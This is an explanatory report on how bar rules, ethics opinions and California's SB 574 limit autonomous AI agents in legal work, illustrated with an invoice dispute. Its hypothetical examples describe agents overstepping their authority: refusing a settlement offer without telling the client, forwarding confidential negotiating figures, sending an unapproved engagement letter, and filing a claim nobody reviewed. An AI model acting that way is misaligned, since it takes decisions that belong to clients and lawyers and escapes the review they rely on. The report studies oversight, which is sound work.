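# Human review and limits on autonomous action for AI tools in legal decision-making

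## What does it mean for an AI tool to act in a legal matter?

Lawyers, companies, insurers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to research the law, summarise documents, estimate what a claim is worth and draft letters and court papers. Some systems, if given the permissions, can also send letters, sign agreements or file claims. Human review means that a person checks this work, before or after it has consequences. Regulators, courts and software companies are still working out which steps need review and who should do it.

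Suppose a supplier sells eight ovens to a hotel and invoices it for $40,000. The hotel does not pay, complaining that two ovens failed and that it lost a banquet worth $9,000. The supplier hires a lawyer, who demands payment. The hotel refuses, the supplier sues, and the hotel counterclaims for the banquet. After some weeks of offers, they settle at $33,000. An AI tool could take part at every stage of this dispute.

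| Stage | Advise | Draft | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Point out that the contract allows interest on late payment | Summary of the contract, invoice and emails | Whether to take the case | Send the client the terms of engagement |
| Demand | Estimate the chance of winning and the cost | Letter demanding payment | How much to demand, and by when | Send the letter to the hotel |
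| Claim | Identify the right court and the last date for suing | The claim document | Whether to sue | File the claim and pay the fee |
| Negotiation | Estimate what the hotel would pay | A counter-offer | The lowest sum to accept | Send the counter-offer |
| Settlement | Warn of the risk in payment by instalments | The settlement agreement | Whether to take $33,000 | Sign, and withdraw the claim |

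Advice and drafts change nothing outside the office until a person uses them. If the tool misreads the contract and puts the interest rate at 12% instead of 8%, a lawyer who notices the error in the draft can fix it in a few minutes. Once the letter has gone out, the hotel has a written demand at the wrong rate. Some acts are also harder to undo than others. If a payment reminder goes out too early, an apology is usually enough. A lawyer can often amend a claim, though the court keeps the first version on file. An offer that the hotel accepts is normally a contract, and the supplier will struggle to get out of it by explaining that software sent the email.

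One party can make a decision that another carries out. If a lawyer sends every counter-offer the tool proposes without opening the file, the tool has in effect chosen the amount. When a client decides to settle for $33,000 and has the tool email the figure, the tool only delivers the client's decision. It is therefore necessary to ask who made the decision as well as who sent the message. A tool can also affect a matter when nobody sends anything. If it puts the file in the wrong queue and the time limit for suing passes, the supplier may lose the claim.

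### Agents and action rights

Most AI that lawyers use is generative AI. A person types a request, the software returns text, and the person decides what to do with it. An **AI agent** plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, a document store or a court's filing portal. An agent given the goal of recovering the $40,000 could read the file, look up the time limit, draft the demand, log the hotel's reply and prepare the next letter without a new request for each step.

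The language model is only one part of an AI agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the others: memory that lasts between sessions, reusable instructions for recurring tasks, protocols for reaching outside services, and a "harness", the surrounding software that orders the steps and applies the constraints. Permissions belong to these outer layers. An **action right** is a permission that lets an AI system do something with outside effect, such as sending an offer or filing a document. Two law firms can therefore run the same model but face very different risks if one connects it to the court's portal and the other lets it save drafts to a folder. A firm can also remove an agent's right to send documents but keep its right to read them, without making its drafting worse.

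Even an agent with no action rights is harder to check than a chatbot. Its draft depends on choices that the text doesn't show, such as which emails the agent opened, which of the hotel's complaints it treated as serious, and when it stopped searching. Meyers and Adler (2026) make this point in *Who supervises the system?*, arguing that lawyers used to supervise an answer and must now supervise "a system of delegated decisions". Meyers is chief executive of Akerman, a large US law firm, and Adler directs its AI governance.

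### Forms of oversight, and who holds the decision

Under **prior approval**, the system stops until a named person accepts, changes or rejects the proposed act. For example, the counter-offer to the hotel stays in the lawyer's queue until the lawyer releases it.

**Later review** means checking all acts, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. For example, a partner might read every tenth payment reminder on a Friday afternoon. This works for acts that someone can still correct by then, and it requires a record of what the tool did. According to Bajina's *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?*, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, suggests that supervisors need information, such as data logs, that lets them reconstruct what an agent did.

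**Escalation** is a rule that makes the system stop and ask a person when a set condition is met, such as a discount above $5,000 or a letter from the hotel alleging that an oven injured someone. It can miss problems that whoever wrote the conditions did not foresee. Firms can combine these types of review in one matter, with prior approval for the court filing, escalation for large discounts and later review for reminders.

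An **unsupervised action** is an act with outside effect that no person approved beforehand, even if somebody reviews it later. Acts under standing instructions are harder to classify. Suppose the supplier tells the agent to accept anything above $32,000, and the agent accepts $33,000, payable over two years. The supplier approved a limit, but nobody approved this agreement, with its instalments and the risk that the hotel goes bankrupt before the last one. The acceptance is better described as an unsupervised action within a limit than as an approved action.

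Much of the professional literature reduces these arrangements to two phrases. A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot continue without them, as under prior approval. A person is "on the loop" when the system runs without waiting for them, but they watch it and can interrupt it. Both phrases are imprecise. "In the loop", for example, applies both to a lawyer who reads each letter and to one who clicks through forty in a minute. Tombs (2026), in *AI in legal practice*, compared guidance from several professional bodies with articles by practitioners and found that "human in the loop" was widely used but almost never operationally defined.

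Lawyers still care about this distinction. One US attorney, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), was happy to prompt a tool and review the result, but balked at a machine "potentially acting on my behalf without that very concrete review".

Prior approval must come from a named person, and who that should be depends on the decision. The client, here the supplier, decides whether to settle and for how much. The lawyer decides what goes into the court papers and is responsible for it, while a supervising partner is responsible for the work of junior lawyers and assistants. At the supplier, a finance officer decides what the accounts show and may have to authorise large payments. If the supplier's insurance covers the hotel's counterclaim, a claims handler at the insurer may decide whether to pay for the banquet. If the parties never settle, the decision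 passes to a judge or an arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties have agreed to use. According to Bloomberg Law's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), recent guidelines for judges in the United States come down to the maxim that AI may assist a judge's judgment but not replace it.

When lawyers make these decisions, they must follow **professional-conduct rules**, which cover duties such as competence, confidentiality, honesty towards the court and supervision of others. In the United States, each state has its own rules, usually adopted by its highest court, and most states base them on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA is a voluntary association and cannot discipline anyone. A state bar or disciplinary office investigates complaints, and in serious cases the court can suspend lawyers or take away their licence.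 In England and Wales, the SRA enforces the rules for solicitors and the Bar Standards Board enforces those for barristers, while tribunals hear the most serious cases. Judges can also penalise misconduct in the cases before them. Because the rules bind lawyers, they do not apply to the company that sold the software, or to a finance officer or claims handler who is not a lawyer.

The word "provision" causes confusion when lawyers and accountants discuss the same dispute. To an accountant, it is a sum that a company records as a liability because it expects to pay, though the amount or the date is uncertain. If the supplier thinks it will probably have to compensate the hotel for the banquet, its finance officer may need to record a **litigation provision** of up to $9,000. Lawyers also use the word for a term of a contract, such as the one that allows interest on late payment, which is more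 plainly called a **contract clause**. An AI tool asked to "review the provisions" could reasonably review either kind, and a different person would have to approve the result in each case.

### How far legal practice uses agents now

A 2026 Legal Futures article by Bajina, chief commercial officer of the supplier Kord, reports that there was currently no evidence of agentic AI in actual use in legal practice. The finding is from *The future of agentic AI in legal practice*, a foresight study by the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales. The publication list in the Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* dates the study to 14 April 2026. According to Tombs, the study draws on interviews, scenarios and comparative analysis, so it did not count how many firms use which tools. It concluded that most of what UK firms call agentic is generative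 AI inside structured workflows, such as document review or contract analysis, with a lawyer checking the output. It calls the marketing around such tools a "press release circus".

The Law Society defines agentic systems as those that "set goals, plan actions and execute strategies without the need for human instruction", and it expressly separates them from AI agents. An agent that received its goal from a lawyer and stopped for approval before writing to the hotel would not qualify. Tombs credits the report with recognising that the more rigorously a lawyer supervises a system, the less sense it makes to call the system autonomous. Solicitors have to supervise, so a search for unsupervised systems among them was always likely to find almost none. The finding is good evidence that the researchers encountered no system running legal work by itself in the UK, but it provides little evidence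 about agents in the ordinary sense.

For a second report, on the courts, the Law Society's researchers interviewed 19 people working at the forefront of legal AI and 11 experts on the justice system. *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that agentic AI was not yet deployed there either. Simpler AI is already in use. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Nuffield Foundation, 2026) records informal use by judges, practitioners and people who represent themselves in England and Wales, and warns that deployment is outpacing independent evidence about its effects.

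Surveys with a looser definition find more use. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, surveyed 1,514 professionals in 27 countries in October and November 2025. Among respondents in law firms, 16% said their firm used agentic AI, 19% that it planned to, 30% that it was considering it and 35% that it had no plans. Among those in corporate legal departments, 18% reported use. The sample probably overstates use, since Thomson Reuters drew it from its own lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI. Only 18% of all respondents were in the UK, so the figures do not directly contradict the Law Society's.

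A month or so earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Agentic AI, the Next Big Thing, Still Unknown to Many Lawyers* (2025) had reported much lower numbers from a survey of more than 750 lawyers. About 5% had used an AI agent for work (12% of those in companies and 4% of those in law firms). Part of the gap arises because Bloomberg Law asked about lawyers' own use, while Thomson Reuters asked about their organisations' use, and one team using agents is enough to make a large firm a user. But more than half of the lawyers in Bloomberg Law's survey did not know what an agent was in late 2025, so the percentages from both surveys should be treated as rough estimates.

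These figures are also a year old. Warren (2026), in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*, compares agents with generative AI, whose organisation-wide adoption among law firms and legal departments rose from 14% at the start of 2024 to 43% two years later. If agents follow the same path, the share is well above 16% by now. The surveys from mid-2026 can't confirm this because they count AI of every kind. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals used AI, mostly for research, summaries and drafting, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers.

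Products have since advanced, and by November 2026 Meyers and Adler were describing systems entering practice that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. They linked to CoCounsel Legal from Thomson Reuters and Lexis+ with Protégé from LexisNexis. This suggests that the profession has some agents, but it is compatible with few of them acting alone, since every step on that list can end in a draft. Thomson Reuters gave its respondents the example of an agentic AI system that researches regulations, drafts a document, identifies the pitfalls and revises the text. That system also needs no right to act in a matter. A firm could truthfully report that it uses agentic AI while its lawyers still send every letter. None of these surveys gives a figure for the firms that let an agent send, sign or file documents.

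## What may a lawyer delegate to an AI tool?

A lawyer may let a paralegal draft a demand letter, provided that a lawyer supervises the paralegal and takes responsibility for the letter. The lawyer may not delegate decisions that belong to the client, such as whether to settle. Ethics committees in the United States apply the same rules to AI tools, mostly without rewriting them.

The texts on what lawyers may delegate differ in authority. The ABA adopted the Model Rules in 1983, according to the preface reprinted in ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), but a rule binds lawyers only once their state adopts it. Comments printed under each rule explain it. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005) includes these comments for convenience, without the court's approval. An ethics opinion is a committee's advisory reading of the rules, and a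 disciplinary body can disagree with it. Most AI-specific guidance is in comments and opinions, so a lawyer who ignores a recommendation about AI has not necessarily broken a rule.

### What the Model Rules require

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. A comment to the rule extends this to the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Lawyers should know what an AI tool does and how it tends to fail, though they don't have to be able to build one. If the tool is an agent, they should also know which actions it is allowed to take. A lawyer who thinks an agent only saves drafts, when its default settings let it send them, has a competence problem even if nothing goes wrong.

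Rule 1.2(a) divides authority between client and lawyer. The client sets the objectives, and the lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter" (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). The lawyer must consult the client about the means but has more freedom in choosing them. According to the State Bar of Michigan, the lawyer's decisions include how to obtain evidence from the other side, which motions to file and which witnesses to call, unless the choice affects the client's overall objectives.

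A lawyer cannot give an agent more authority than the lawyer has. Murray (2026), in *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy*, describes a lawyer who has an agent negotiate a settlement with the opposing lawyer without telling the client about the AI or getting consent. Murray, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, lists this as a problem under Rule 1.2 and Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to keep clients informed and consult them. Suppose the client is a supplier, and the hotel on the other side offers $28,000 at midnight. The agent refuses within a second. The refusal may be sensible, but the supplier never heard about the offer and might have preferred quick money. A comment to Rule 1.4 tells lawyers to pass on settlement offers promptly unless the client has already said what to do with them.

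Rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule, bars a lawyer from revealing information about the representation unless the client gives informed consent, the work impliedly requires the disclosure, or a listed exception applies. The lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure. Most discussion of AI under this rule concerns what lawyers type into a tool, because the company that runs it may keep the text or train a model on it. An agent that can read the whole file and send email could also disclose information itself. For example, it might forward the hotel a thread in which the supplier names $32,000 as its lowest figure.

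Under Rule 2.1, a lawyer must exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice. The rule does not mention delegation, but a lawyer who passes on a conclusion without forming a view of it probably does not comply. Florida's comment to its version of Rule 5.3, which the Florida Justice Association reproduces, says explicitly that work needing the lawyer's independent judgment and participation "cannot be properly delegated to a nonlawyer employee". An AI estimate that the hotel would pay $34,000 can inform the lawyer's advice, as an accountant's figure could. But if the estimate is the only reason the lawyer can give for refusing $33,000, the lawyer has probably not exercised any judgment.

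Rules 5.1 and 5.3 deal with supervision. Rule 5.1 makes a firm's managers responsible for having measures that keep its lawyers within the rules, so it applies when a junior lawyer runs an agent carelessly. Rule 5.3 requires similar measures for nonlawyers. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, which follows the Model Rule, requires managers and direct supervisors to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that an assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's duties.

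Under the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a lawyer is also responsible for an assistant's conduct if the lawyer orders or knowingly ratifies it, or is a manager or supervisor who learns of it in time to limit the damage and does nothing. A partner who reviews the week's payment reminders on Friday and finds that they misquoted the interest rate therefore has to correct them. If the partner never checks, they may lack the knowledge that this part of the rule requires, but they are unlikely to have made reasonable efforts.

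### Why a rule about assistants covers software

In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". Meyers and Adler think the change partly anticipated AI, since the comments now also covered technology-enabled services. One comment gives the example of an internet-based service that stores client information. The rule also suits software because it never relied on the assistant's own professional duties. It makes the lawyer responsible, on the assumption that the assistant has no legal training and that no disciplinary body can punish the assistant.

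The rule's wording fits AI tools less well in some states. A comment published by Washington Courts defines a nonlawyer under the rule as an individual, which a language model is not. Lawyers there could still have a duty to supervise the company that provides the tool or the employee who operates it.

The practical differences between a human assistant and an AI agent matter more than the wording. A partner who finds a mistaken 12% interest rate in a letter can ask the paralegal where it came from, and may learn that the paralegal used an old template. If the partner asks a language model, the reply is newly generated text that may not describe how the error arose. A log of what the agent opened and did is better evidence, if the firm keeps one. A paralegal also has a reason to be careful, because an employer can warn or dismiss a careless one, whereas an agent has, in Meyers and Adler's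 words, "no license to lose".

AI agents and paralegals also differ in the scale of their errors. A paralegal who misreads a rate usually does so in one file, or in a few before somebody complains. An agent working from a faulty instruction could demand the wrong rate in a thousand files by the evening. A lawyer can find this error by reading any one of the letters, and the firm can correct the instruction once for every file. But if the lawyer reviews the work later, the letters will already have gone out. Errors that occur only in unusual files, such as contracts with a handwritten amendment, are harder to catch because a sample may not contain any of those files.

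Murray concludes that the existing principles are sufficient but difficult to apply. Meyers and Adler are less confident, and write that agents act with an autonomy the Model Rules "do not squarely address". The two views are partly compatible. The rules already make the lawyer responsible when an agent sends a bad letter, but they don't specify how many of a thousand letters the lawyer must read, or whether to read them before or after the agent sends them.

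### How much checking Opinion 512 asks for

The ABA's ethics committee gave its main answer in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Muchman, 2024) calls the opinion "thoughtful guidance", though Muchman sat on the committee. The opinion concerns generative AI, and the committee had in mind a lawyer who asks for text and then uses it. Most later state opinions start from it.

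The committee wrote that the appropriate degree of review depends on the tool and the task. Brainstorming arguments needs less checking than researching case law, and a tool designed for legal work may need less than a general chatbot. Some work stays with the lawyer however good the tool is. The committee advised that lawyers may not rely on generative AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. It also advised lawyers to obtain informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from its inputs. Lawyers should also consult the client, it advised, when the tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as one based on an assessment of how the case is likely to end.

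One sentence of the opinion allows for less independent verification of a tool made for legal practice or used for a discrete task, particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) repeats the sentence word for word and adds the slogan "trust but verify". The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this advice wrong. It describes a lawyer who has used a research tool for some time and never seen it invent a case, so checks less and files a fake citation. Such inventions are the best-known form of **hallucination**, false content that an AI system presents as fact. The article also finds the opinion inconsistent. The committee called generative AI "a rapidly moving target" but treated past experience with it as a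 guide, and it cited a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

The opinion has a reasonable defence. The committee separately warned that submitting unverified AI work to a court can breach Rule 1.1 and the duty of candour in Rule 3.3, so the lawyer in the example may not file the citation unchecked. Partners also check an experienced paralegal's work less closely than a new one's, and a tool would save little time if lawyers had to redo everything it produced. The critic's own proposal, that lawyers verify outputs "according to risk", is close to this position. The critic and the committee now disagree mainly about whether familiarity with a tool is a reason to check it less.

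The critic has the better argument on that point. An AI tool, unlike an experienced paralegal, can change over a weekend if the software company replaces the model behind the same screen. Lawyers also notice only the errors they look for, so a good record may partly reflect light checking. The opinion's defence is strongest for court papers and weaker for other documents, because a judge never sees a demand letter with the wrong interest rate or a counter-offer based on a misread contract.

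The committee's example of contract review has a similar weakness. The committee suggested that a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise might test the tool on some of them and, if the summaries are accurate, not read the rest by hand. The critic objects that the example leaves out the stakes, whether the sample is representative and whether the tool has changed since the test. A small sample can also miss errors. If a tool misreads 20 contracts out of 1,000, a random test of 50 would include none of the 20 about 35% of the time, and the lawyer would then rely on all 20 bad summaries. This may be acceptable for sorting the contracts into piles, but a buyer who needs to find every contract that lets a customer cancel would want more checking.

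### Oregon and Alabama on agents

Two state bars addressed agents directly in 2026. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, answers "Yes, qualified" to whether lawyers may use chatbots to communicate with clients and potential clients. The opinion covers marketing and client intake, and does not give lawyers general permission to have agents run cases.

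Oregon's qualifications are fairly demanding:

- The lawyer must understand how the chatbot stores information and responds to prompts, and must be able to monitor and change its answers.
- The lawyer should investigate the company that sells it, and any other companies whose software it relies on.
- The chatbot should carry clear disclaimers, should not give legal advice, and should not mislead people about the lawyer's experience or results.
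- A responsible lawyer should receive automatic notice of each conversation and review it promptly, though trained staff may do the review.
- The lawyer should interview each prospective client before taking the case, partly because a chatbot may not recognise that somebody is too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly.
- Where a prospective client has disclosed enough information, the firm must promptly enter the person in its system for detecting conflicts of interest.

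Most of this is later review, because the lawyer reads the conversation after it ends. For a chatbot's autonomous actions, the bar recommends prior approval by a lawyer, which it calls "prudent" but does not require. Its example is an agent that, to gain a client, sends an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the letter may give the firm a client it never chose. If the supplier received such a letter from the firm that already acts for the hotel, the firm would have a conflict of interest that an apology might not resolve.

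The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-01, which covers legal practice in general, regards AI as a nonlawyer assistant and recommends that lawyers treat its drafts like those of a first-year associate. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that Oregon applies Rule 5.3 to the company providing the service and does not treat the agent itself as the assistant. Oregon's reading puts more emphasis on the vendor's credentials, security and contract terms, and Alabama's on the work, but both bars want lawyers to vet the product and read what it writes.

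Under Alabama's stricter advice, lawyers should never delegate "legal judgment, negotiation, or strategic decision-making" to AI, and should review client communications before the tool sends them. For agents, the bar recommends a documented human checkpoint before any action, a written list of what the agent may and may not do on its own, and regular audits of its activity logs. It also warns that lawyers should review the results when an employee without legal training uses the tool, since the employee may not recognise a misstatement of law.

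The bar recommends both a list of tasks that agents may do autonomously and a human check before an agent acts. If the check covered every action, the list would seem unnecessary. The two are consistent if the list covers work inside the office, such as searching the file or preparing a draft, and the check covers actions with effects outside it, but the bar does not draw that line explicitly. Its example of a hazardous agent drafts a response to the other side's questions as soon as a file opens, emails it to the client, enters the deadline in the calendar and updates the firm's records. A firm might reasonably allow the calendar entry and the record update without approval, although an error in the calendar can do more harm than a clumsy email.

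The opinion also reprints ten proposed commandments for legal agents, written by Steven Cordero and published by Akerman, the firm Meyers leads. One is that the agent shall not hallucinate, which no developer can guarantee through instructions. The bar accepts that such principles do not replace a lawyer's oversight. Other states are still revising their advice. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and now addresses agents, at the request of the state's supreme court.

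### Who decides what in the invoice dispute

The table below shows roughly how the rules and opinions divide the work on the supplier's claim against the hotel. An AI tool may do the work in the right-hand column if a lawyer supervises it.

| Stage | The client decides | The lawyer decides | AI may do under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Whether to hire this lawyer | Whether to take the case | Summarise the contract and emails, search for conflicts of interest |
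| Demand | Whether to press for payment, and for how much | Which legal grounds to rely on | Calculate interest, draft the letter |
| Claim | Whether to sue | Which court to use and what to allege | Look up the time limit, draft the claim, fill in the court's form |
| Negotiation | The lowest sum to accept | How to argue and when to make offers | Estimate what the hotel will pay, draft counter-offers, log replies |
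| Settlement | Whether to take $33,000 in instalments | What to advise, and whether the wording protects the client | Draft the agreement, track the instalments |

A client can authorise a lawyer in advance to make some decisions. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* reproduces a comment that lets a lawyer rely on such an authorisation unless circumstances change materially, and lets the client revoke it at any time. The supplier could therefore set its lawyer a limit of $32,000, though the lawyer should still ask before accepting instalments. The comment does not mention passing the client's authority on to software. Opinion 512 and the Alabama opinion both count against letting an agent negotiate alone.

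Sending and filing are not in the table because whether an agent may do them depends on the steps that come before. An agent can email a counter-offer once the supplier has approved the figure and the lawyer has approved the text. For payment reminders, a lawyer might approve the wording and dates once, let the agent send each reminder, and review the log later. It is unclear whether that single approval satisfies Alabama's checkpoint before any action.

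The right-hand column also does not show how much checking each task needs. Looking up the deadline for suing is routine work that firms have long given to junior staff, but it deserves closer checking than a summary of the emails because a wrong date could cost the supplier the whole $40,000.

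## Which actions have regulators and legislatures closed to AI systems?

Opinion 512 and most of the state opinions that followed it advise lawyers on how closely to check an AI tool's work. A smaller group of texts, most of them from 2026, list acts that an AI system may not perform by itself, such as filing a document or negotiating a claim. California has gone furthest. Its State Bar has issued guidance on agents and drafted changes to the conduct rules, and its legislature has passed a statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's bar association has adopted guidelines, and Florida's bar is considering an opinion. Most of these texts are strongly worded, but their legal force varies widely.

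### California's limits on agents

The State Bar of California, a public body that licenses lawyers, wrote its guidance on agents in response to an August 2025 letter from the California Supreme Court. A working group watched live demonstrations of agents before revising the earlier version (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*). The bar's board approved the new one in May 2026.

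The guidance sets its firmest limits on dealings with the courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. The State Bar of California also tells lawyers not to let AI systems "autonomously file documents, communicate with the court, or make representations" on their behalf. An agent may therefore draft the supplier's claim against the hotel and fill in the court's form, but it must then wait for a lawyer's approval. The word "autonomously" suggests that the agent may submit the document once it is approved, since a lawyer has made the decision. A two-line email asking the clerk about a hearing date would also need approval, because it is a communication with the court.

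The meaning of "representation" is less clear. The term appears under the duty of candour to the court, so it most naturally means statements to a judge, but a lawyer could also read it to cover a message telling the hotel's lawyer that the supplier has no other offers to make. Another passage covers that message anyway, by barring lawyers from letting an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice or act in a representative capacity "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review". This limit is weaker than the one on filing because it doesn't require a lawyer to approve each message in advance.

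Under the guidance, lawyers also must not deploy an agent in a way that lets it send client information externally on its own, whether in messages, filings or data transfers, "without appropriate safeguards and human review". The reviewer need not be a lawyer, so a trained paralegal could do it. The bar doesn't state when the review must happen, but prior approval is the safer interpretation for anything sensitive, because a confidential email can't be recalled once the recipient has read it.

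Even a payment reminder contains client information: who is owed money and how much. A firm might argue that using a fixed template, locking the recipient address and reading the log weekly are enough safeguards for reminders. That argument is easier to make in California than in Alabama, where the bar recommends a human checkpoint before any action by an agent. The argument would not work for a counter-offer that the agent writes itself, because the agent could include the supplier's lowest figure.

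One sentence in the guidance goes much further than the others, making lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". If a firm took this literally, a lawyer would have to approve every calendar entry and every summary that an agent writes for its own later use. Elsewhere the bar takes a proportionate approach, requiring lawyers to oversee a system more closely the more autonomous it is. Mohebbi and Brewer summarise the changes this way, and it is the only approach that a busy firm could follow.

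The guidance also asks lawyers to reassess a tool periodically and whenever they give it a new kind of task. This addresses one of the main objections to Opinion 512, that it let lawyers check a tool's work less carefully once they were familiar with the tool.

This is all advice on how existing rules apply. Mohebbi and Brewer call the document a resource for lawyers while further rules are considered. If an agent filed the supplier's claim without approval, a disciplinary charge against the lawyer would have to be based on a rule or statute, such as the duty of competence. The guidance would still make it hard for the lawyer to argue that nobody could have known of the risk.

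### The draft changes to California's conduct rules

The Supreme Court's letter also asked the State Bar to consider putting the guidance into the comments to the conduct rules. The bar's ethics committee has produced two drafts, which differ on how much a lawyer must verify.

California's March 2026 draft amendments to its lawyer conduct rules would have required a lawyer to verify independently any AI output used in representing a client. After public comment, the committee approved a narrower version on 12 June. Under the new comment to Rule 1.1, lawyers should exercise professional judgment over every aspect of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In this version, the explicit duty to verify applies only to legal authorities,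 such as cases and statutes, that the lawyer cites to a court, a client or another party.

Suppose the tool's letter to the hotel demands the mistaken 12% interest and cites no cases. Under the March draft, the lawyer would clearly have had to check the rate. Under the June draft, the lawyer has to exercise judgment about the letter. A sensible lawyer would check the rate, but one who didn't could argue that judgment didn't require it. In return, the June draft doesn't require lawyers to verify every result independently, which would be unrealistic for a lawyer who uses AI to sort 10,000 emails by date, since it would mean doing the whole job again.

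The other amendments are more modest:

- A comment to Rule 1.4 would require lawyers to keep considering, throughout a case, what they should tell the client about their use of technology.
- A comment to Rule 1.6 would treat information as revealed if a lawyer exposes it to an AI tool and there is a substantial risk of misuse, considering whether the tool retains the data or trains on it.
- A comment to Rule 3.3 would require lawyers to check that no authority they cite to a court is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context.
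- Comments to Rules 5.1 and 5.3 would require firms to have policies on AI and to instruct their nonlawyer staff about it.

None of these summaries mentions agents, although the court specifically asked about them. The limits on filing and sending would therefore stay in the guidance even if the court adopted every amendment.

The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026. Mohebbi and Brewer note that the Supreme Court would have to adopt any change, and a month after the deadline California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026) still described the new rules as "on the horizon". There was no sign of adoption by early December. Adoption would also have a limited effect, because under California's Rule 1.0 comments guide the interpretation of the rules but are not a basis for discipline.

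### What SB 574 enacts

The legislature moved faster than the court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 75–0 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39–0. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which adds a section on AI to California's Business and Professions Code. The section's most disputed sentence reads, "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."

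The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that a later amendment added that sentence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, covers a version without the ban, but it explains the general concern behind the bill. It describes a California lawyer's brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, cites a researcher's count of 1,641 legal decisions involving hallucinated content, and concludes that generative AI is unsuited to practising law unsupervised. Much of its reasoning is about GPT-4, a model from 2023, so it is a weak guide to what systems can do in 2027. The ban applies regardless of accuracy, so a lawyer may not delegate the practice of law even to a generative system that never makes a mistake.

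The statute then sets conditions for a lawyer who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law":

- The lawyer must not enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a system unless access to it is restricted to the lawyer and to authorised people with a duty to keep it confidential.
- The lawyer must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of outputs, including all citations, and to correct errors in any material the lawyer uses.
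- The lawyer must disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents submitted to it.

The statute's duty to verify covers outputs in general, so it largely restores what the ethics committee removed from its March draft. A lawyer who sends the letter without checking the 12% rate may comply with the narrower comment on citations but still break the statute. The statute requires only "reasonable steps", which makes its duty more manageable than the one in the March draft, because a lawyer who has 10,000 sorted emails could reasonably check a sample of them.

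The confidentiality condition is stricter than the State Bar's guidance in one respect. The guidance lets a lawyer put confidential information into a risky tool if the client gives informed consent, but the statute has no such exception. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports the law firm Holland & Knight's view that lawyers may have to stop using some consumer tools.

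A separate part of the statute bars any paper filed in court from containing citations that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". This applies whether the citation came from AI, a paralegal or an old brief. An earlier version required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" the authority, but the legislature struck out "read and", as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows. A lawyer could now argue that checking a case in a trusted database is enough. But Holland & Knight suggests that verification may include confirming that the case supports the lawyer's point, which would probably require reading at least part of it.

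SB 574 doesn't mention agents or regulate who or what may send or file a document. It covers only generative AI, so it doesn't affect older software that files a form at a set time according to fixed rules. If an agent built on a language model files the supplier's claim before anyone has read it, the lawyer's problem under the statute is that nobody verified the citations and that the lawyer may have delegated the practice of law.

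According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the January version of the bill imposes no independent penalties, and courts and the State Bar would enforce it against lawyers through their existing powers. The enacted sections on lawyers and arbitrators also contain no new penalties.

### The dispute over "delegate"

Fraser (2026), in *California SB 574*, argued shortly before the bill passed that the ban could remove most uses of AI from legal practice. Fraser, a lawyer in tax, trusts and estates, notes that the other duties require lawyers to take care, whereas this one forbids delegation entirely, so supervision would be no defence. The argument also depends on how broadly California's courts have defined the practice of law. In *People v. Merchants Protective Corp.* (1922), the court quoted with approval a definition that included legal advice and the preparation of legal instruments and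 contracts. A later court held that software making customised suggestions about court filings went beyond clerical help and counted as practising law. If drafting and choosing forms are the practice of law, Fraser reasons, a lawyer may not give them to AI and then review the result.

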